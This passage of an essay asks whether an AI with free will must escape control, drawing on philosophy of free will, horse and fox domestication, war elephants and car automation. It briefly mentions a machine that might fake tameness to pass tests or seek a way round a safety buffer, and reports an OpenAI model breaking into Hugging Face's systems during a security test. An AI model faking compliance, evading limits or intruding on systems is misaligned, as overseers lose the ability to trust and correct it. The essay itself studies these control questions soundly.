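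A year later Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, applied List's conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. His two examples are Voyager, a program that plays the video game *Minecraft* and sets itself tasks there, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Martela argues that nobody can make sense of either without assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions, and he concludes that both have "functional" free will. He does not claim that they are conscious or that they have what he calls physical free will, which would require their intentions to change the physical chain of causes. List rejects the division between functional and physical free will because it may make the functional kind look inferior.

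If Martela is right that Voyager has free will, it is a counterexample to the first inference, since anyone at the keyboard can close the game. Spitenik would be much harder to stop, but mainly because somebody armed it and sent it after a target. Martela did not infer that such machines are beyond control. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes him as saying that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct AI and should therefore know enough moral philosophy to teach the AI well.

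### Directing people who have free will

People direct one another all the time. A city that wants fewer cars in its centre charges drivers to enter, and some of them freely decide to take the bus. Employers get people to work by offering wages. Parents spend years teaching children to tell the truth, and the children usually regard their honesty as their own. List notes that giving people information and motives usually influences them more effectively than acting on their brains directly. On his account, people are free because they have beliefs, desires and the ability to act on them, and others use these same features to influence them.

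Free choices can be easy to foresee as well. List himself dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he still chooses freely. A host who wanted him to try the elderflower cordial could offer it with wine as the only alternative.

This kind of control has limits, as the case of Martin Luther shows. In 1521 the Emperor Charles V demanded that he renounce his criticism of the Church, and Luther reportedly replied, "Here I stand; I can do no other." In List's reading, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he would not do. Charles had nothing to offer or threaten that outweighed them. Charles then also failed to arrest Luther, but this was because a powerful ally, a German prince, hid him in a castle. If Luther had wanted a bishopric, he would have been just as free, but Charles could have directed him much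 more easily.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, worries more about what a machine believes than about whether it is free. He thinks that controlling a system that believes it may be conscious and have rights "may well be impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026). In *Microsoft AI CEO*, an article carried by Mint, he complains that Anthropic, a competitor and supplier of Microsoft, trained its Claude models on a document that raises the possibility that Claude has interests deserving moral weight. A system that thought it was entitled to refuse might well be harder to manage. But if the belief came from training, as Suleyman says, the system's makers had control over that belief and could have trained the system differently.

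### An agent whose designer chose its desires

Wages and arguments work on a person who already has wants, but a machine's designer can go further and choose the wants. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* points out that when a language model fails in training, engineers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until it succeeds, rather than trying to convince it to do better. If somebody uses this method to give a robot the desire to obey, can its obedience be free?

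Philosophers have discussed a similar question about human beings for decades, in what they call manipulation arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives their general form. An agent who has been manipulated into an action is not free or responsible, even if he meets every condition that compatibilists set. An agent whose action was determined by earlier causes does not differ from him in any relevant way. Therefore nobody whose actions are determined is free or responsible.

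Derk Pereboom's version (2001) has four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage after weighing his reasons, and the killing fits his character and desires.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly as he deliberates |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | His home and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist |
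| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world made him that way |

Most people who hear Case 1 feel that Plum is not responsible. Pereboom then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in Case 4 either. A robot under remote control resembles Plum in Case 1. A language model is closer to Plum in Case 2, although the strict childhood in Case 3 shows that some human training also bypasses persuasion.

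Compatibilists have two main replies. According to the soft-line reply, one of the early cases differs from ordinary life. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, argues that if the neuroscientists in Case 1 produce Plum's thinking for him, he is hardly acting at all, whereas an ordinary man acts even if his actions are determined. According to the hard-line reply, Plum is responsible in all four cases. Its supporters start from Case 4, where Plum's responsibility is at least an open question, and argue back to Case 1.

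The soft-line reply is plausible for Case 1 but much less so for Case 2, where nobody interferes with Plum after his life begins. Alfred Mele's zygote argument (2006) involves even less interference. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, and uses them to calculate which zygote (fertilised egg) she must create. It grows into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man, who thirty years later thinks carefully about what to do and brings about the event she wanted. According to the argument, Ernie is not free, and an ordinary person in a deterministic universe does not differ from him in any way that matters to freedom.

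Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, distinguishes four ways of understanding the zygote argument and concludes that none threatens compatibilism. One natural objection is that if determinism makes Ernie unfree, the argument assumes what it was meant to prove, and if Diana's plan makes him unfree, the argument does not apply to ordinary people, whom nobody planned. Mele acknowledged part of the problem, writing that a reader's feeling that Ernie is unfree counts for less if it comes partly from a prior belief that determinism excludes freedom.

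We can answer the question of control without resolving this dispute. If the hard-liners are right and Ernie is free, then a free agent does precisely what his maker intended, and the first inference, from freedom to loss of control, is false. Now suppose that Ernie is unfree and that Diana made a mistake in her calculations. His actions are just as determined as before, but he does something she never wanted, so the second inference, from lack of freedom to control, is also false. Diana's success depends on whether her calculations are right and, afterwards, on whether she can still correct Ernie. AI developers are in a much worse position than Diana because they choose the training but cannot calculate everything that will come of it.

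Much of the argument about Plum and Ernie also concerns blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns against confusing whether determinism rules out free will with whether it rules out moral responsibility. Neither answer is much use to someone still trying to stop a runaway machine.

Libertarians would say that the robot built to obey is not free unless its choices are open in their sense, and sceptics would say that it is not free at all. A compatibilist can call it free if it considers refusing, understands what refusing would lead to and complies because it prefers to. Such a robot also meets John C. Wright's condition that only a being that could disobey can obey, since in McCarthy's sense it can disobey but won't. But its obedience is only as reliable as its preferences, so the designer has to get them right.

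### Machines that originate nothing

A precursor of the second inference appears in the notes that the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested that people who share her view often mean that a machine can never surprise them, and replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had calculated carelessly. A critic might credit the surprise to Turing's creativity rather than to the machine, but Turing observed that one could say the same when a person or a book surprises somebody. He thought the mistake was to assume that anyone who knows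 a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He also proposed building a machine that learns as a child does, and expected that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

People can lose control of consequences they set in motion themselves, as the sorcerer's apprentice did with his broom. This is true even if whatever comes out of the engine follows from what somebody put in, as Lovelace held. She may have been right about that, and Turing's reply does not show that machines originate anything in a deep sense.

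In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills all but one of a spaceship's crew. HAL seems to become so complex that it turns against its operator and frees itself from its original program. The philosopher Edward Ballard (1978) called it "a confusion" to suppose that more complexity and more programming could free a mechanism from mechanism. He thought circuits might come closer and closer to human behaviour, but considered it irrational to conclude that a machine could become human.

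List quotes a passage from Dennett that challenges this view. Dennett writes that a human being consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, and nothing else. If people are still free, then being made of mechanisms does not rule out freedom. Even if Ballard is right about HAL, four astronauts are dead, and the survivor has to take some of HAL's circuits apart to regain control, whatever his views on mechanism.

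*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* makes a modern version of the second inference. It holds that no AI system has free will, because all of them are completely deterministic, and that people keep "far-reaching control possibilities" over machine learning, because they specify the algorithm, the training data and the task. Many chatbots in fact pick their words partly at random, though McCarthy thought that randomness makes no difference to free will. The bigger problem is that people can specify how a system learns without knowing what it will learn.

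*No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) is an editorial published in July by The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Its summary line calls the break-in an example of systems behaving "exactly as they were designed to – by us".

The phrase is true if it means that the model's behaviour came from the way people built and trained it, and it usefully reminds readers who is responsible. The investor Roger McNamee makes a similar complaint in the Los Angeles Times, that AI companies evade accountability when they describe their products as going "rogue". But the phrase can also mean that the model did what its designers wanted, which doesn't follow from the absence of free will. A bridge has no free will either, but it can collapse in the wind even though its engineers wanted it to stand.

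### A cart that follows its rule

A very small machine can be fully determined and still surprise and disappoint its maker. Suppose a toy cart runs on a track of 1,000 numbered squares. From an even-numbered square, it goes to the square with half that number. From an odd-numbered square, it goes to the square with three times that number plus one. Its maker wants it to reach square 1 and stop there. From square 6, for example, it visits 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1.

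She tries every starting square from 1 to 26. The cart always comes home within 23 moves and never goes beyond square 160, so she reasonably expects the same from square 27. From there it goes back and forth for 35 moves and reaches square 395. The rule then gives 3 × 395 + 1 = 1,186, so the cart drives off the end of the track.

The cart has no will, and its rule involves no chance. It behaved exactly as she designed it, yet it did something she did not want. The accident was predictable in principle, because she could have worked through the 36 moves on paper. But the rule comes from the Collatz problem, and mathematicians find it hard to say in general how far a given start will lead without working through the moves. With only 1,000 squares, she could test every start, whereas the developers of a language model cannot test every prompt that somebody might type.

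Some deterministic devices can act contrary to any prediction they are given. *Ten Testable Properties of Consciousness* considers an automaton that takes a prediction of its own decision as one of its inputs. If such a device has a red lamp and a green lamp and always lights the one that was not predicted, any prediction fed into it will be wrong, but an observer who keeps the prediction secret can be right every time. The device still has no more free will than the cart, and it is no harder to unplug.

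In ordinary life too, people can often predict something without being able to control it, or the reverse. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot stop it. The cart's maker could have saved the cart without predicting anything, by putting a solid buffer at square 1,000.

The cart would not look for a way round the buffer, because it never compares actions. A machine that chose its actions by their results might look for one if the buffer stood between it and its goal. It would need a goal, some knowledge of the track and a procedure for comparing moves, like the one in McCarthy's chess program. Every step of that procedure could be as deterministic as the cart's motion.

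## What do tamed horses and other working animals show?

A horse wants things and acts to get them, unlike a toy cart that follows a rule along its track. Yet people have ridden horses for more than 4,000 years, and a child can learn to stop a pony several times her weight. This counts against premise 3 of the old argument, that a thing with aims of its own follows them instead of its owner's.

### Pressure and release

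A riding horse weighs about half a tonne, so its rider cannot hold it back by force and has to work through something the horse wants. *Rein Tension Signals Elicit Different Behavioral Responses* describes the usual method, negative reinforcement, in which the trainer removes something unpleasant when the animal does the right thing. To slow the horse, the rider tightens the reins, which pull on a bit (a bar in the horse's mouth) or a noseband. He starts lightly, pulls gradually harder until the horse slows, and then lets go at once. The horse learns that slowing ends the pressure, so it slows sooner next time.

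The horse learns from the release of pressure, so bad timing spoils the lesson. If the rider keeps pulling after the horse has slowed, the horse gains nothing by slowing. According to *Teaching Direction Control in Horse Riding*, inconsistent or excessive pressure makes horses anxious and resistant. The International Society for Equitation Science warns in its *Training Principles* that misused conditioning can lead to aggression, escape or apathy. It also advises trainers to give a light signal just before the pressure. With practice, the horse responds to the signal alone, and the rider seldom needs the pressure.

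A rider also needs his horse to ignore things, and trainers use habituation to teach this. *The Contribution of Equitation Science to Minimising Horse-Related Risks to Humans* explains that a trainer can expose a horse to something frightening little by little, keeping the horse calm throughout. A future police horse might hear a drum from across a field, and a week later from across the yard. If the trainer rushes, he may cause sensitisation instead, making the horse react more strongly to the drum and to other things as well.

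All this depends on reading the animal's state. A rider watches the horse's ears and feels its back tighten, but even an experienced rider can think a horse is calmer than it is. *Effects of pre-conditioning on behavior and physiology of horses* reports an experiment in which horses repeated a five-metre task. They gradually needed less rein pressure, finished faster and tossed their heads less, which suggested that they were less stressed. But their heart rates did not show the same improvement until the recovery period.

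People were training horses thousands of years before there was a scientific account of how animals learn, which dates from the mid-twentieth century (McLean, 2017). Few specialists now support the popular theory that the handler must be the dominant or "alpha" member of the herd. Horse & Hound's *‘Leadership and dominance shouldn’t be used to train horses’* reports that the equitation society regards dominance and leadership as human ideas that should not be the basis for handling horses.

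Pressure and release work because the horse has aims. If the horse did not mind the bit, the rider could not use it to teach the horse anything. The horse stops to get relief, which is its own aim, and the rider gets the halt he wanted. Premise 3 does not account for the fact that a keeper can often arrange things so that the animal gets what it wants by doing what he wants.

### When a horse bolts

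The arrangement fails when the horse wants something much more than it wants relief from the bit. Horses are prey animals and fear new things by nature. *The Contribution of Equitation Science to Minimising Horse-Related Risks to Humans* adds that sudden or erratic movement may resemble a predator's attack, and can startle a horse even when the object is familiar. If a plastic bag blows out of a hedge and the horse bolts, getting away from the bag matters far more to it than the pressure in its mouth. Pulling harder may only alarm it more. The rider has lost control until the horse tires, feels safe or lets him turn it.

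*Horse-riding hazards* (Franzén Lindgren, Hammarqvist and Ahl Hulme, 2023) reports an average of 1,756 acute horse-related injuries and three deaths a year between 1997 and 2014 in Sweden, where about 500,000 people ride regularly. If all the victims were regular riders, that would be about one injury a year for every 285 riders and one death for every 167,000. *Equestrian Injury Presentations to a Regional Trauma Centre in Ireland* (Abdulkarim, Juhdi and colleagues, 2018) counts 149 horse-related cases among 30,700 emergency visits in one year at a hospital in Tullamore. These figures include kicks, as well as falls from horses that were obeying their riders, so the number due to bolting must be smaller.

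*Epidemiology of horse trauma* (Neville, Hicks and Neville, 2024) calls horses "large, strong, temperamental, and unpredictable", which is fair. A rider's control is good enough for hundreds of thousands of people to rely on it every week, but it sometimes fails badly.

### What breeding changes

Unlike training, which has to be repeated with every foal, domestication changes what animals inherit. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* indicates that it has made animals docile without removing their wills or dulling their minds. Domestication has mostly altered how readily an animal shows a behaviour, without eliminating the behaviour. Farm pigs are less vigilant than wild boar but still have a strong urge to build nests. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of people, the birds became calmer but were just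 as keen to perch and bathe in dust. The review adds that the cognitive abilities of domesticated animals have changed only marginally.

For horses, some of the evidence comes from ancient DNA. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Selection at the GSDMC locus in horses*, followed 266 genetic markers through a series of horse genomes from different periods. If a variant becomes common much faster than chance would allow, horses that carried it probably left more offspring, perhaps because breeders preferred them. The team found two important cases:

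- **ZFPM1**, a gene that affects behaviour in mice, came under selection about 5,000 years ago. Liu and colleagues infer that taming was one of the earliest steps towards domestication.
- **GSDMC** came under intense selection from about 4,750 years ago, and the favoured variants were common by about 4,150 years ago. The gene is linked to body shape in horses, and to spinal anatomy, coordination and muscular strength in mice.

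CNRS's *Animal domestication*, a press release from the French research organisation behind the study, says that the behavioural mutation probably made horses more docile. This is uncertain because the evidence about behaviour comes from mice, and nobody can test the temperament of horses that died 5,000 years ago. The stronger signal concerns the horse's back. Early breeders needed an animal that could carry a rider as well as tolerate one. Ludovic Orlando, a senior member of the team, told Horse Journals' *Genetic Mutations Made Horses Gentle — and Changed Human History* that training methods also played a crucial part, although they left no genetic trace.

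### Foxes that nobody trained

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Novosibirsk, Siberia, that separated breeding from training. "I want to make a dog out of a fox," he told Lyudmila Trut, the student who later ran the work for him. They started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia.

*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how researchers selected foxes for tameness. Starting when each pup was one month old, an experimenter regularly offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the researchers sorted the foxes into three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit when handled, Class II foxes allowed handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation the researchers needed a higher class, the "elite", for foxes that sought people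 out, whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The researchers usually let only the tamest 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. They did not train the foxes and strictly limited their contact with people.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 (1999) | 70 to 80% |
| 58 (2017) | About 70% |

Breeders can estimate the effect of such a rule with the formula R = h² × S. R is the expected gain in the offspring, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. Trut's group found that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively farm foxes reacted to an experimenter. If h² is 0.35 and the parents score 10 points above average for tameness, their pups should average 3.5 points above it. The researchers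 could repeat this gain in every generation, and they kept S high by rejecting nearly all the males.

The team also bred a second line of foxes for aggression towards people. In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, the geneticist Trut describes moving embryos between tame and aggressive mothers. The pups took after their genetic mothers. When tame pups born to an aggressive vixen ran to the cage door wagging their tails, she growled, seized them by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

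The two lines of foxes are a problem for premise 4, that people can control animals because animals have weak minds. There is no reason to think one line was much cleverer than the other, yet one sought human company and the other would bite any hand it could reach. A weak mind is therefore not enough to make an animal manageable. It may still be necessary, because even the cleverest fox has a far weaker mind than its keeper.

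Breeding did not determine everything a tame fox would do. In 1974 Trut moved into a small house with an elite vixen called Pushinka, who at first raced about and would not eat. Pushinka calmed down after a week or so and later liked to lie at Trut's feet. One evening she heard footsteps, ran at the night guard, who was a stranger to her, and barked like a guard dog, which she had never done before. She stopped barking when Trut spoke calmly to the man.

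Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) show in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that Belyaev started with farmed foxes, although popular accounts often say he turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. Breeders on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada had farmed foxes since the 1880s, and theirs were unusually friendly. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs from the island to start an industry in Russia. Tests of 24 foxes from the experiment found only Canadian lineages in their maternally inherited DNA. Belyaev was therefore selecting among differences that already existed, which explains why the foxes changed so quickly.

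Trut had written in 1999 that the founding foxes came from farms and were tamer than wild foxes, so the criticism applies more to the popular story than to her paper. The critics mainly dispute the claim that selection for tameness also produced floppy ears, patchy coats and other typical features of domestic animals, and researchers still disagree about this. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the history but calls the critics' criteria too restrictive. Nobody in this dispute denies that selection made the foxes tamer.

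This history shows that control depends heavily on the animals a breeder starts with. When Belyaev tried to domesticate wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity, and he gave up. Selection can strengthen a tendency only if some animals already have it and the breeder can get them to reproduce.

### Tame but never domesticated

Selective breeding is not essential either. For centuries elephant keepers in Asia mostly caught their animals in the wild and trained them, because a female carries her calf for nearly two years and the calf cannot do heavy work until its teens. Indian princes hunted with tame cheetahs, which hardly ever bred in captivity, and falconers took their birds from wild nests. In the 1890s the British banker and zoologist Walter Rothschild drove through London in a carriage pulled by zebras, though nobody has ever domesticated zebras. As far as anyone knows, zebras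 are no cleverer than horses, which is another reason to doubt that horses are docile because their minds are weak.

Elephants are the most interesting of these animals because they are very strong and much more intelligent than horses. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) treats them as an early autonomous weapon. Each war elephant had a mahout, a driver who worked closely with it and directed it with commands and body language.

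Mahouts, or elephant drivers, sometimes lost control of their animals in war. When King Antigonus Gonatas of Macedon besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his elephants, which panicked and fled. Antigonus afterwards kept pigs among his elephants to get the elephants used to them. In 1023 agents of an Indian ruler drugged the drinking water of the elephants of Mahmud of Ghazni, whose empire centred on what is now Afghanistan. The elephants wrecked the camp, and Mahmud ordered his men to kill them, but the mahouts regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover. Mahouts also got elephants drunk before battle to make them fiercer, but this made them harder to direct.

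Some armies were prepared to kill their own elephants if they lost control of them. The Roman historian Livy writes that the Carthaginian general Hasdrubal's elephant drivers carried a mallet and chisel at the Battle of the Metaurus in 207 BC. If an elephant turned on its own side, the driver hammered the chisel into its neck. This was an effective off switch because the driver sat within reach of the neck and the elephant did not know what the chisel was for.

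### Partners, mahouts and handlers

Several writers have used this history as a model for living with robots and AI. Kate Darling's *The New Breed* (2021) is the best-known example. She argues that people have long worked with animals such as oxen and carrier pigeons because they have abilities people lack, and that robots should likewise add to human abilities instead of replacing people. She accepts that robots are not alive and do not feel, but prefers the animal comparison mainly because the usual comparison with human beings is more misleading. Her comparison helps weaken the assumption that a robot must be a rival, but it is less useful for working out how to stop one. Robots also differ from dogs in that a manufacturer can alter their behaviour overnight.

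Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024), in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, use the comparison to recommend that organisations "tame" an AI system, by dealing with bias and other harms, and then "habituate" it to a particular workplace. They say the AI should have some freedom to make suggestions and give warnings, as a horse does when it refuses to go forward into danger. People should keep control through rules and oversight, and bear the final responsibility.

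Jarrahi and Ahalt use their terms more loosely than a horse trainer would. A horse that habituates to drums stops reacting to them, whereas a company that adapts its software to a hospital is doing ordinary product development. More importantly, they admit that riders trust horses they can predict, while general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT are opaque and can perform inconsistently. They suggest that narrower models, trained on good data from one field, may partly solve this.

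Feldman and colleagues propose that armies use specialist operators, modelled on mahouts (elephant drivers), to watch how a weapon's AI is behaving while other soldiers run the battle. By their account, King Pyrrhus of Epirus similarly separated the mahout's job from that of the soldiers who fought from the elephant's back. The operators could switch between several models or turn the AI off. If the enemy jammed communications, a second AI that had learned from the operators would take over supervision, and a simple rule-based program would withdraw the weapon if the system drifted too far. They concede that elephants and people learn from one another socially, while current AI systems mostly train alone on large and costly datasets. They also warn that an enemy who finds one flaw in a model can defeat every weapon that runs it. The second AI is the weak part of the scheme because it would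 take over when no human could correct it.

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that soldiers and doctors who work with opaque AI should see themselves as handlers rather than users, like people who work with dogs. A dog handler doesn't need to know how the dog's brain works, but learns from long acquaintance when it is likely to misbehave. Wood therefore wants handlers to help train an AI system, try to trick or break it, accompany it in the field and have a say in its repair. He notes that a hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch on command, but the retriever bolts over every obstacle while the guide dog takes care not to endanger its owner. Two AI systems trained differently could differ in the same way.

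Wood is also the most explicit about where the likeness fails:

- One AI can run on many machines at once, so a single fault can spread across all of them.
- Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while an AI errs because of bad data, faulty code or enemy interference, and a single error may point to a defect in the whole system.
- Soldiers may grow too fond of machines that armies mean to be expendable. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot.
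- A dog can be sincere, and it is unclear how an AI could be.

The handler's feel for his dog is the part of Wood's proposal that transfers least well to machines. He develops it over years with one animal, whose body shows fear and excitement in ways people have learned to recognise. A chatbot can sound equally calm when it is right and when it is badly wrong, and an update may replace the system its handler had got to know. Wood's advice to join in the training and look for failures still applies, because it does not depend on this feel.

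### The keeper's liability

The law has long assumed that people can control dangerous animals well enough to be held responsible for them. Feldman and colleagues cite the principle of *scienter*, Latin for "knowingly", under which an owner or handler who knows that an animal behaves dangerously is responsible if it injures someone. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied a modern version of the rule to horses. Something frightened the horses so badly that they broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where a driver hit one and was seriously injured. The keepers had not been careless about the fence, but they were liable because they knew that horses behave this way when they panic.

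Wood similarly makes handlers responsible for AI systems. This would prevent a handler from blaming the machine, but it is fair only if he can stop the machine or refuse to deploy it. A horse's keeper chooses the horse, the field and the fence. Someone whose employer hands him a finished AI product may have made no comparable choices, in which case the company that built or bought it is more like the keeper than he is.

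### Six conditions

People have controlled animals with wills of their own under several conditions, though rarely all of them at once.

| Condition | How it helped with animals | Could it hold for machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the keeper can use | The horse seeks relief from pressure, and food | Yes, if developers manage to instil the wants they intend |
| Selective breeding | Each generation comes from the tamest parents | Yes, by retraining systems and choosing among versions |
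| Dependence on the keeper | He supplies food and shelter | Yes, while people control the electricity and the computers |
| Limited power | One animal can do harm in only one place | Yes, if people limit its tools, connections and copies |
| Readable signs of trouble | The ears go back or the head tosses | Only in part |
| A weaker mind | The animal cannot plan round its keeper | Not for the machine that the old argument imagines |

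Developers can test thousands of versions of a program in the time a vixen takes to raise a litter, and they can adjust a system directly, whereas Belyaev had to wait for a better fox to be born. But both methods select for behaviour in a test. A fox that licked the experimenter's hand at seven months was not pretending to be tame so that he would let it breed, but a sufficiently clever machine might pretend in order to pass the test.

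An animal's dependence on people does less to keep it under control than it seems to. Several of Trut's tame foxes escaped, and all of them came back after some days, probably because they could not have survived in the wild. Horses can survive there, as the mustangs of the American West show, but most riding horses stay manageable. Dependence is therefore more a safeguard for when training and breeding fail than a cause of obedience. With a machine, it is a safeguard only as long as someone is willing to cut off what the machine needs, and a hospital that relies on the machine may be unwilling to do so.

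Limited power is the condition that people can most clearly control. A bolting horse endangers its rider and anyone in its path, but it is usually back in its stable by evening. A machine with a will of its own could be equally limited if it ran on one computer and had few tools. Its owners would have to accept that it could do less for them.

The history of taming and breeding cannot show whether the sixth condition is essential, because every working animal has had a weaker mind than its keeper. A horse may learn to slide back a stable bolt with its lips, but it will not behave well for months in the hope of being sold to a careless owner.

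## What do cars show, with and without a driver?

A car cannot plan ways around its owner or be frightened by a plastic bag in a hedge, but it can still go out of control. On ice, it can slide straight ahead with its wheel turned fully to the left. This counts against premise 1 of the old argument, which holds that a tool, usually a car in the examples, is controllable because it has no aims.

A driver may be unable to stop a car in time even though the car has no aims of its own. Once the brakes are on, a car needs about v² ÷ (2μg) metres to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second, μ is the grip between tyre and road, and g is 9.8. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), that is about 14 metres on dry asphalt, where μ is around 0.7, and about 98 metres on ice, where μ is around 0.1. A driver who takes a second to react travels another 14 metres before braking. If a child steps out 30 metres ahead,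 the driver can just stop in time on the dry road, but not on ice.

A car has no will of its own, but its brakes can fail, and it can roll down a hill if its owner forgets the handbrake. Even a car that responds perfectly to its driver is dangerous if he is drunk. The lack of a will is therefore not enough to make a machine controllable, let alone safe. It may still help, and the years when cars replaced horses are a rough test of how much.

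### From horses to cars

Early motorists thought it would help a great deal to replace the horse with a machine that had no will of its own. Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That* quotes a reporter for *The Horseless Age*, a motoring magazine, who called the runaway horse an "untamable beast" that killed or maimed someone almost every day. This contradicts the old argument, which treats the horse as a creature that people can tame.

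Horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900, according to the transport researcher Eric Morris's *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (2007), quoted in Legally Sociable's blog post *Figures* (2012). Morris put the death rate per head about 75% above that of 2003, when cars killed 344 people. But with populations of about 3.4 million in 1900 and 8.1 million in 2003, the rate was only about 37% higher.

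Modern cars are a poor guide to what happened when the horses left, and figures from the changeover are patchy:

| Measure | Horse-drawn traffic | Motor traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in New York | 200 (1900) | 290 (1914) |
| Deaths per 10,000 vehicles | 16.9 (Chicago, 1916) | 27.2 (whole US, 1915) |
| Accidents per 5 million miles, Chicago, about 1912 | Just over 26 | Just over 12 |

The 1914 figure comes from *Topics of Public Interest* (1915), a column in a medical journal, which adds that trolleys and wagons killed another 288 New Yorkers that year. The city had grown to about 5 million people, so cars alone killed roughly as many people per resident as horse traffic had in 1900. The national rate comes from *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online*. The accident rates come from a Chicago safety commission, whose report appeared in the newspaper article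 *Streets Safer Than the Chicago Homes*.

The early car looks deadlier than the wagon per vehicle but about twice as safe per mile. Both could be true if the average car covered about three and a half times as many miles in a year as the average wagon, which is plausible. The comparison is loose because it sets one city against a whole country and mixes deaths with accidents. People at the time also disagreed. At a London inquiry in 1913, Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, argued that motor vehicles caused proportionally no more accidents than the traffic before them. *London Street Accidents* (1913), a newspaper editorial, replied that deaths from motor traffic were nevertheless rising fast.

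Cars had no will of their own, so they couldn't bolt or kick as horses did, but people still caused accidents. *The Automobile* (1901), a note in another medical journal, blamed accidents in Buffalo on speed and careless or novice drivers. It also complained that steam cars frightened horses, so for a while cars probably made some horses bolt.

The horse's will had some advantages for its owner too. Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business, Continued* reports that 1,215 horses strayed or were stolen in Chicago in 1916, and all but 26 came back to their owners. Of 3,295 lost or stolen cars, 959 stayed missing. Cars were no doubt easier to strip and sell, but a loose horse also tends to walk home, while a car, like any machine without aims of its own, goes wherever the person at the controls takes it, even if that person is a thief.

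Cars later became far safer without gaining aims of their own. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, American deaths per 10,000 vehicles fell from 33.38 in 1913 to 1.66 in 2021, probably because of better brakes, tyres, roads and traffic laws.

### What is left for the person to do

Cars have since begun to take over the driving. The engineering body SAE International sorts them into six levels of automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, explains Levels 2 to 5 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

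| Level | What the automation does | What the person on board does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or manages speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and manages speed | Stays alert and ready to take over at all times |
| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when the car asks |
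| 4 | Drives in specified conditions and never needs the person to take over | Chooses the destination and can ask the car to stop |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions (no such car exists yet) | The same as at Level 4 |

The levels rank how much of the driving the machine does, not how much control people have over it. A driver at Level 2 still sets the destination and can override the car with the wheel or brake at any time, but in practice her control depends on whether she is paying attention. IIHS warns that supervising is so monotonous that people's attention flags, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

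At Level 3, the driver may read a book until the car signals her to take over. If the signal comes ten seconds ahead at 60 mph, the car travels about 270 metres while she puts the book down, looks up and works out why she is needed. The handover problem is that the signal is most likely to come when the road has become too difficult for the car, so she has to take over in hard conditions with little time to prepare.

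### The person kept for emergencies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), long before cars could drive themselves. Designers thought human operators were unreliable, so they automated everything they could. The operators had to do whatever the designers had not managed to automate, watch the machinery, and take over if it failed.

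Bainbridge saw several ironies in this. Operators who no longer run a plant by hand lose the skill, yet taking over requires more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. They also lose touch with what the plant is doing. Before automation, she wrote, operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Even a keen person cannot keep paying attention to a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. So the best automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the most spending on training.

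The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 followed this pattern closely. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots at the controls had no training in flying that aircraft by hand at high altitude. Although they had every control they needed within reach and the aircraft had no will of its own, they stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

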